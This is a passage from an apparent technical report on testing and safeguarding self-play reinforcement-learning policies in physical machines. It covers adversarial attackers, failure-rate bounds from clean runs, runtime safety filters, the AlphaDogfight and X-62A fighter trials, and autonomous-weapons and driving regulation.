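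*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete recent test of a physical competitor. Two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres each try to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained their policy with a safety filter and compared it with eight alternatives. Against its strongest opponent in this group, the policy's loss rate was 11 percentage points higher than its win rate, while the gap for the alternatives was 54 to 75 points.

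Wu and colleagues call this number *empirical exploitability*, but they measured it only against opponents trained to play the game well and trained no new attacker against the finished policy. The nine-round Go program would also have looked safe if tested only against attackers it had already faced. Their theoretical guarantee assumes a perfect filter, policies at equilibrium and an opponent that also makes only safe moves, so it doesn't cover an attacker that falls over, like the one that beat the runner. Some opponents in the simulated tournament had no filter, which is reassuring, but they weren't trained to exploit the policy.

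### From the Go board to machines

The KataGo results show that self-play can leave a serious weakness in a policy that beats every ordinary opponent. The problem isn't specific to Go, as Gleave and colleagues had already found it in simulated bodies. In all three real races run by Pasumarti and colleagues, a weak drone that nobody had trained as an attacker made a better one crash, which suggests that hardware doesn't remove the problem.

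The success rates may not carry over to physical machines. An attacker in Go can practise millions of times against an exact copy of the program, and its moves are always carried out exactly. Someone who wants to crash a particular drone would need a copy of its policy and a good simulator, and the attack would then have to work despite the sim-to-real gap. A posture that works only when the joint angles are accurate to the nearest degree might fail on a robot with worn joints. The attacker's body also limits what it can do. The sumo attackers had to stay upright and did worse than the blocker that could lie down. A drone that flies at another risks its own destruction.

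Other differences favour the attacker. Letting KataGo search for longer before each move lowered the attackers' win rates, but a drone policy that issues 50 commands a second has little time to look ahead. It is more like KataGo without search, which lost every game to the ring attack. The attacker may also only need to make the drone crash, which is easier than beating it in a race. A crash is more serious than a lost game of Go because it may injure someone.

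In driving and other general-sum settings, the test needs a different measure. A policy that brakes when a car cuts in gives way to an aggressive driver, which may be what its developers want. Gleave and colleagues avoided general-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in them. An attacker rewarded for any collision would ram the victim, and no policy can always prevent that. The developer should therefore reward the attacker only for crashes that a competent driver would have avoided, or penalise it for those it causes. This requires a rule for assigning fault. Wu and colleagues blame the robot that was moving faster towards the other at the moment of contact, which is easy to calculate but would sometimes blame the wrong driver in traffic.

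A developer needs to test whether an attacker's physical limits protect the policy. It makes sense to train the attacker in simulation with realistic limits on its speed, strength and sensors, then replay its best tactics on hardware at low energy. An attack that works only without those limits is less urgent to fix, but it still shows where the policy is fragile.

### What a few clean runs can show

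Physical tests are expensive, so they are usually few. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher failure rate would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
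|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. The first two rows match the five one-on-one races and 13 solo flights of Geles and colleagues' policy, so even a failure rate of 40% against the champion would be compatible with the race results. If one run fails, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 473 runs instead of 299. Some papers, including that of Wang and colleagues, report two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, which split the 5% between the two ends. For five runs without a failure, the upper end of such an interval is 52%.

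Ten trials are common in robotics but leave a lot of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues tested each policy against a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. As defender, their policy broke a safety rule once, which puts an upper limit of 39% on its true rate of violations. As attacker, it scored seven touchdowns and the best alternative scored five. If both policies had a 60% chance of scoring in each trial, a gap of at least two touchdowns would appear in about half of such comparisons. The person also reached higher speeds against their policy than against the others, so the trials weren't equally hard. One alternative broke no safety rule in ten trials as defender, but it wandered across the field and never stopped the person from scoring.

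These limits apply only to the kind of opponent and conditions in the test. When the old ring attacker won none of 50 games against the repaired KataGo, the upper limit on its win rate was 5.8%. That limit was correct for the old attacker, but the retrained one won 47% of its games against the same network with far more search. For the camera robot, 9 clean segments with random changes to its input give an upper limit of 28% on the failure rate, but the calculated changes succeeded every time. An attacker searches for situations where the policy fails instead of drawing them at random, so more clean runs against ordinary opponents can't set a limit on what it will find.

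The formula also requires independent runs. Geles and colleagues flew three races with three autonomous drones each, and all nine flights finished. Nine independent successes would give an upper limit of 28%. But drones in the same race share the air and the tracking system, one drone's mistake can affect the others, and a single collision can end two flights. Counting races instead gives three successes, and an upper limit of 63% on the share of races with at least one failure. The nine flights provide as much information as somewhere between three and nine independent flights, depending on how strongly the flights in a race affect each other. Even separate races aren't fully independent if they happen in one afternoon, in one room and with one pilot.

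### A checklist for claims of robustness

A reader who wants to judge someone else's claim can look for the following:

1. **The tested version.** The report identifies the exact policy, safety filter and settings, and nobody changed them between tests.
2. **The opponents.** It lists them all and explains where they came from. Ten checkpoints from one run count as roughly one opponent.
3. **A new attacker.** Someone trained attackers against the final version, after the last repair. The report gives their number, their training time, what they could observe and how they could act.
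4. **The worst result.** A table shows the result against every opponent. An average or an Elo rating doesn't replace it.
5. **The task itself.** The policy still does its job. *UC-PSRO* (2026), a study of simulated swarms, at first found that self-play made a policy about ten times less exploitable. The researchers withdrew the figure when they realised that both policies in the comparison had learned to avoid their mission, so it mostly reflected small differences in how they hid from the enemy.
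6. **The definition of failure.** The report defines failure before the tests, counts crashes separately from defeats and explains how it assigns fault.
7. **The number of independent runs.** It gives an upper limit as well as a percentage, and treats drones in the same race as one group.
8. **The number of training runs.** Results from several random seeds show whether the method is reliable. Results from one seed describe only that policy.
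9. **The physical evidence.** The report separates simulated results from real ones, and says whether anyone tried the strongest attack on hardware.
10. **The wording.** "None of our eight attackers won more than 5% of games after 100 million steps" is a claim that the evidence can support. "The policy can't be exploited" is not.

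## Putting the policy in charge of a machine

Even careful testing leaves some weaknesses undiscovered, so a developer who puts a self-play policy in charge of a real machine also has to limit the damage they can do. Every machine needs protection against faults such as a loose propeller or a flat battery. Competitive training adds five hazards of its own:

| Hazard | Example | Main safeguard | What remains uncovered |
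|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics that rely on simulator errors | Box surfing in hide-and-seek | Moving to the real machine in stages | Errors that matter only at full speed or in rare conditions |
| Risk accepted in order to win | A drone whose reward makes overtaking pay at an 11% chance of success | A larger crash penalty and a runtime safety filter | Dangers that the filter's rules leave out |
| Unfamiliar opponents | The weak drone that led a better one to crash in all three of their races | Varied opponents in training, new attackers in testing, and a person who can take over | Behaviour that no tester tried, and failures too fast for a person |
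| Tactics that endanger the other party | The drone that forced its rival into a gate frame | A penalty for causing danger and a minimum separation | Harm without contact, and cases where fault is unclear |
| Further learning after approval | A policy that forgets an old skill as it learns a new one | Frozen weights, and new tests for every new version | Wear, new hardware or new surroundings, which change results while the policy stays the same |

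Tactics that endanger others are the easiest to overlook, because most safeguards protect the machine they run on. A drone can keep a safe distance from every obstacle and still leave its rival no room to pass. Its flight log would contain no violation, even if the rival crashed.

### From the simulator to full speed

In a staged transfer, the policy moves to the real machine in steps, and each step adds some reality while a failure is still cheap:

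1. **Software.** The policy runs in a second simulator with different physics, and the developer logs every breach of the safety rules.
2. **Hardware in the loop.** The policy runs on the machine's own computer and electronics, but a simulator supplies the sensor readings and nothing moves.
3. **Low energy.** The real machine moves slowly, on a tether or behind padding, or a small, cheap machine takes its place.
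4. **Full speed.** The machine first runs alone, then with a partner who follows a script, and finally with an opponent who is free to compete.

The developer should decide before each step what conditions must be met to move on to the next, and should return to the first step after any change to the policy.

The second step matters because the same network can give different answers on different computers. Lockheed Martin's team found this at the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16 fighters that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that identical networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were about one part in a million. But the policy acted 50 times a second,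 and each action affected what it observed next, so the differences grew until some wins became losses. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently.

They responded by training the policy with its observations cut off after six decimal places and its commands after two. This removes most small differences but not all, because two nearly equal numbers may fall on either side of a cut-off. For example, 0.0099999 and 0.0100001 become 0.00 and 0.01 when cut off after two decimal places. A developer should therefore run the final tests on the processor that will control the machine.

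With cost in mind, Heron Systems, the small company that won the contest, planned to use commercial drones with a wingspan of two or three feet for its low-energy step. Its vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the company chose them partly because it expected to crash them. At first, the drone would receive its opponent's position over a data link, as the agent had in the simulator. The engineers would make this information more realistic only after the drone flew reliably. This order makes the cause of a failure much easier to find because only one thing changes at a time.

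A small drone still can't reproduce the forces on a fighter, and a slow flight can't reproduce the airflow at full speed. Simulators also leave out constraints that matter only to a real machine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations for the first AI dogfights in a real jet had no rule against overloading the airframe until engineers added one before the live flights. Adding a rule this late changes which tactics work, so the policy needs retraining or at least retesting.

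### What a runtime safety filter does

A runtime safety filter checks the policy's commands while the machine is moving and changes those that would lead out of a set of safe states. Many filters use a *barrier condition*:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here h is a safety margin, such as the distance to a wall, and the machine is safe as long as h isn't negative. The symbol ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, which is negative when the margin shrinks, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the condition allows it to shrink. If α is 2 per second, a drone 3 metres from a wall may approach at up to 6 metres per second, and a drone 1 metre away at up to 2. At the wall, it may not move any closer. A machine that starts with a positive margin and always meets the condition therefore never reaches a negative one. In the usual design, the filter passes a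 command that meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

The machine must also be physically able to meet the filter's condition. A drone that slows just enough to meet it has to decelerate at α times its speed. If the drone can brake at 7 g, or 68.7 metres per second squared, and is flying at 22 metres per second, α can be at most 3.1 per second. At that value, the filter allows 22 metres per second only when the wall is at least 7 metres away, which is twice the distance the drone needs to stop. Designers can avoid requiring this extra distance by defining the margin as, for example, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance.

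No simple formula gives this margin for a fast aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter, Guardrails, that computes it in flight. The filter needs a *backup manoeuvre* that is known to end safely, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this turn immediately, and h is the smallest margin along that path. As long as h isn't negative, the aircraft can still make the turn safely.

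Guardrails doesn't look for the closest safe command. It mixes the operator's command with the backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × (operator's command) + λ × (backup command), where λ = e^(−βh)

If β is 1, the backup manoeuvre contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and all of it at a margin of 0. The filter noticeably changes the operator's command only near a limit, whether the operator is a person or a policy.

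The team tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. A human pilot flew it and tried to break the limits. In one test, he tried to push through an altitude ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, he repeatedly tried to cross a virtual fence for ten minutes and never did. The team completed all 14 planned test points in five flights.

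These results are encouraging, but the filter didn't enforce the limits perfectly. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the filter used a simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter sometimes intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. A stronger response from the filter would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control. Even if the 14 successes were independent, they are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five.

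The tests also had no policy flying the aircraft and no other aircraft to avoid. Singletary and colleagues leave collisions with nearby aircraft to future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. That network had learned to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. A network trained to beat a rival would probably push against the filter's limits much more often.

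### Stopping distance and close racing

A racing drone shows how much room such a filter can take up. At 22 metres per second with 7 g of braking, the stopping distance is:

v²/(2a) = 22²/(2 × 68.7) ≈ 3.5 metres

If braking starts 50 milliseconds after danger arises, the drone covers another 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 metres, for a total of 4.6 metres. Halving the speed cuts the total to 1.4 metres, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. This is one reason to start physical tests at low speed. If a weak battery allows only 5 g of braking at full speed, the total rises to 6 metres, so a filter that assumes 7 g would no longer guarantee that the drone stops in time.

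The gap that a drone must keep from the one ahead depends on what the filter's designer assumes about the other drone:

| Assumption about the drone ahead | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| It keeps a steady speed while the follower closes in at 5 m/s | 0.4 m |
| Both fly at 22 m/s and it suddenly brakes at 7 g | 1.1 m |
| It hits a gate at 22 m/s and stops dead | 4.6 m |

The racing policy of Geles and colleagues, by contrast, receives no proximity penalty until another drone is within 20 centimetres. A filter based on the worst case would keep it 4.6 metres, or about a fifth of a second, behind the drone ahead, so it could hardly ever overtake on the same line. A filter based on steady speeds would allow close racing but wouldn't prevent a pile-up if the leader hit a gate.

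Dodging helps less than one might expect. Moving 30 centimetres sideways at 7 g takes about 0.09 seconds, during which the drone flies 2.1 metres forward. With the delay included, it has to start dodging 3.2 metres away. These figures ignore the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can brake or dodge. The organiser of a race between unmanned drones might reasonably accept an occasional collision, but an operator flying above a street would have to keep the larger gap and accept slower flight.

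### Can a rival exploit a filter that always yields?

In theory, a filter that prevents crashes can also remove the other side's reason to be careful. Suppose a drone can cut in front of a rival just before a gate. Some ordinary rivals won't yield, so a large enough crash penalty makes cutting in not worth trying. But a rival with a perfect filter yields every time, so cutting in is always worthwhile, no matter how large the penalty is.

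Self-play could easily find this tactic if one side's training opponents carried such a filter, but direct evidence is scarce. The pilot in the Guardrails tests attacked the filter from inside the aircraft it protected, which is a different problem. Wu and colleagues trained their four-legged robots with a filter but did not train an attacker to exploit it.

The closest evidence comes from the AlphaDogfight final, in which Heron's agent, Falco, beat an F-16 instructor, call sign Banger. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the contest, describes real-life training rules that forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other, which the simulator didn't enforce. Banger thought that years of obeying such rules had made him reluctant to risk a collision, and that the AI exploited this. But this is one pilot's explanation after a defeat, and both sides routinely broke the 500-foot limit. Falco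 had trained against other agents, so it had probably learned to take such risks in general rather than to exploit cautious pilots.

The camera-based driving policy of Rowe and colleagues yielded to aggressive cars and often got stuck. It had no filter, but a car whose filter always yielded might also get stuck once other drivers noticed.

A filter that sometimes refused to yield would discourage rivals only by causing crashes, so something else has to discourage them. In a race, the organisers can penalise a drone that forces another's filter to intervene. On a road, traffic law and dashboard cameras provide some deterrence. The developer can also train the policy with its filter switched on, so that it learns to avoid positions where it would have to give way. Before deployment, testers should train an attacker that earns reward each time it makes the filter intervene. If the attacker can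 stop the machine at any time, the filter has prevented collisions but created a way to disable the machine.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Fighter aircraft are the most demanding test so far of how people supervise such policies, because they are fast and often carry a crew. The published accounts describe the safety arrangements in some detail but give less detail about how the policies learned.

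Eight teams entered the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and supplied practice opponents. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), APL's most advanced opponents learned by self-play without human examples. The newest agent played against a pool of its earlier versions, faced the stronger ones more often, and joined the pool once it won often enough. APL gradually made the task harder and tried to avoid extra rewards for particular manoeuvres, because such rewards can encourage unintended behaviour.

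Heron's Falco used PPO and a league that Darcey compared to AlphaStar's. According to Aviation Week, the league contained 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Heron said Falco had 31 years of simulated flight experience. Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, trained against 30 other opponents as well as itself. Pope and colleagues limited each opponent's share of the games to between 0.2% and 11.7%, so that no opponent disappeared from training or dominated it.

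DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Falco beat Banger 5–0 on 20 August 2020. Falco relied on aggressive head-on passes that Heron hadn't programmed. Darcey thought these had emerged because the agents in the league had become so good at conventional flying that many of their contests ended in draws. Agents that flew more dangerously then won more often, and the league kept the winners. The contest selected for risk because nothing in the simulator penalized a near miss and a draw was worth less than a win.

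The result is weak evidence about real combat, and DARPA's programme manager spoke of a "limited environment". Falco had perfect information about both aircraft, while Banger relied on a virtual-reality headset. He didn't feel g-forces, which spared him some strain but also removed a familiar cue. Unlike the agents, he could learn during the event. In the fifth fight, he tried to lure Falco down to the minimum altitude. This was a sensible tactic, because Heron's agents had earlier broken that limit in almost half of their defensive situations. The company had since worked on the problem, and Falco stayed above the limit.

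Darcey also expected trouble if Falco flew alongside people. A human wingman wouldn't make the same head-on passes, and an agent that relied on its partner to make them would respond badly. The problem can therefore arise between allies as well as opponents, just as it does between two cars that follow different conventions at a crossing.

### The X-62A, VENOM and the Gripen

AlphaDogfight was preparation for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-sized aircraft. The first AI dogfights between real jets took place in 2023, when agents flew the X-62A against human-piloted F-16s.

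The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI independently of its software, though they never had to during the dogfights. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and only later included nose-to-nose encounters. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the speed at which the two aircraft approached each other, they were little more than a second apart. A safety pilot could hardly notice a mistake, decide and act in that time, so the separation limit and the gradual build-up probably did more for safety at that range than the pilots' ability to disengage the AI.

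That is a good record, but nobody outside the programme can judge how strong the evidence is. The Air Force classified the outcomes of the dogfights, and the public accounts don't give the number of engagements. The accounts also differ on whether the programme's 21 test flights included the dogfights or came before them. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Many of the changes may have had nothing to do with the policy, but the flights still tested a series of different systems, so a clean flight with one version is weaker evidence about the next.

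The engineers also learned to load new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off. This makes research much faster, but in regular service it would also make it easy to fly a version that had passed fewer tests than the last one. The aircraft should therefore accept only versions that an independent tester has approved, and record which version was in control at every moment.

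Before a later flight in 2024, Johns Hopkins APL monitored the safety and training rules in software and set up communication links between the pilots and the ground team. That May, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat while an AI agent flew the X-62A at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of another jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His flight showed confidence in the safety arrangements but added only one more trial. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A tests left out, including real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries. A policy that is weak mainly against unfamiliar opponents could do well in such tests and still fail when it meets one.

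In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit called VENOM. The kit works without changes to the aircraft's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that the converted jets first made airworthiness flights in June and that a test pilot stays in the cockpit throughout. The next programme will fly several agents at once and study combat beyond visual range. DARPA's programme manager, James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about whether such agents would perform well and deserve trust in real warfare. AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range are already routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

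In November 2026, Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that the Swedish manufacturer Saab had flown its own agents on the Gripen E, an operational fighter, in combat trials beyond visual range. The agents had accumulated millions of hours in simulators. Saab says it built safety and control into the development process from the start, but the announcement doesn't include the number of flights, the results or a description of how a pilot would take over.

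The public record supports a firm statement about self-play only for the agents that stayed in the simulator:

| Agent | What its developers have disclosed about training | Where it flew |
|---|---|---|
| APL's advanced opponents | Self-play against earlier versions | Simulator |
| Heron's Falco | A league of 102 agents | Simulator |
| Lockheed Martin's agent | Earlier versions of itself and thirty other opponents | Simulator |
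| X-62A dogfight agents | Billions of simulations; opponents undisclosed | Real aircraft |
| VENOM F-16 agent | Undisclosed | Real aircraft |
| Saab's Gripen E agents | Millions of simulated flight hours; opponents undisclosed | Real aircraft |

The X-62A agents may well have been trained partly by self-play, because Lockheed Martin and EpiSci, another AlphaDogfight entrant, worked on both programmes. But the accounts describe the AI only as having taught itself in simulation, which could also mean training against scripted opponents. These flights are good evidence that people can supervise a learned policy in a fast jet, but not yet that self-play produces safe pilots.

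### Who is responsible?

Supporters of AI in fighter aircraft point first to its speed and consistency. A policy doesn't tire or lose consciousness in a hard turn, and it can correct its course many times a second. Tim Grayson, then a director at DARPA, hoped pilots would leave handling the aircraft to AI and concentrate on decisions that need judgement. Darcey likewise said the aim was to support pilots and make their work safer. Human dogfighting is dangerous even in training, and Valpiani cited dozens of mid-air collisions among two types of American fighter over a few decades. Software already takes control of the F-16 to steer it away from an impending crash, and this automatic collision-avoidance system has saved a number of lives.

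However, engineers can write down what it means for the collision-avoidance system to avoid the ground, and test whether it does. A self-play policy has learned to win, and may choose a manoeuvre that no engineer has considered. Such a policy may also be less consistent than it sounds, since Lockheed Martin's agent could win or lose the same fight depending on which processor it ran on.

Critics ask who is responsible if such a policy kills the wrong person. Engineers chose its reward and opponents, testers approved it, a commander sent it out and a pilot may have been watching. Each of them can say that somebody else made the important decision and that nobody specified the tactic. The second excuse is weak, because a developer who can't predict every tactic can still calculate how much risk the reward makes worthwhile, train attackers against the finished policy and freeze the version that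 passed testing. An investigator can check whether the developer took these steps. That makes it much harder for everyone to blame the machine, though it doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

The other main objection is that these policies could escalate a conflict. Two countries' policies would normally meet for the first time in a real encounter. If one had learned to make close passes, the other side might mistake a pass for an attack and respond before anyone on the ground knew what had happened. The risk is plausible, but there is no basis for quantifying it because nobody has published a test of how two such military systems would interact.

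Supporters reply that a person stays in charge. The debate intensified in 2026, when Bloomberg News reviewed a revision of the American military's targeting doctrine. According to the Bloomberg story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a person currently initiates an action. In the revised doctrine, the Pentagon envisions systems in which AI initiates the action and a person monitors it. The Pentagon argues that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems, and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

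The two statements are compatible, since the official described present practice and the doctrine concerns the future. But if machines are necessary because people are too slow, monitoring offers less reassurance, since the person watching will often be too slow to stop the machine. When aircraft are one second apart, human control has to consist mainly of decisions made beforehand, such as where the aircraft may fly, how close it may come to others and whether it may use force. A filter can enforce the first two limits but can't judge whether an attack is lawful, because that depends on more than distance and altitude.

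The methods are *dual-use*, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. PPO is public, and Geles and colleagues trained their racing policy on a consumer graphics card. Research on pursuit by small drones could help to remove an intruder from an airport or to hunt a person. Safety research is dual-use too. The US Air Force funded Guardrails, whose developers had first tried the approach on quadrotors, where it stopped a drone flying at over 100 kilometres per hour before it reached an invisible fence. Restricting publication would therefore hinder safety research as well as misuse, and would do little about what is already public. Controlling who may deploy an armed system, and what evidence they need to do so, seems more promising.

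### Which rules apply, and what evidence they demand

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic tests, including tests against adversaries who adapt, and for further tests after a system changes. Certain weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. For a self-play policy, the requirement to test against adaptive adversaries matters most. A high win rate against the policy's own past versions wouldn't meet it, but testing against attackers trained against the frozen policy would be a reasonable start.

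Anyone who relies on the directive should check its current wording, because American policy was changing quickly in 2026. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon and argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The definition determines which systems need the additional approval. In December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new command, which the defence secretary had proposed only two months earlier.

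UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated driving systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The manufacturer has to provide safety documentation for an audit and pass tests on a track and in real traffic. UN regulators had planned a vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft calls for monitoring after the car goes on sale and for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Manufacturers need to check the adopted text and the law of each country where they want to sell.

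Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres between incidents would add little to such a safety case, because every other road user in that test was a copy of the policy. The case would also have to address the two cars in Tartu that crossed without colliding but gave way in the wrong order, since a car on the road will foreseeably meet human drivers who expect priority. A stronger case would include tests with volunteers in a driving simulator, tests on a closed track and supervised driving in traffic. It would also have to cover updates, because retraining after approval produces a different policy from the one approved.
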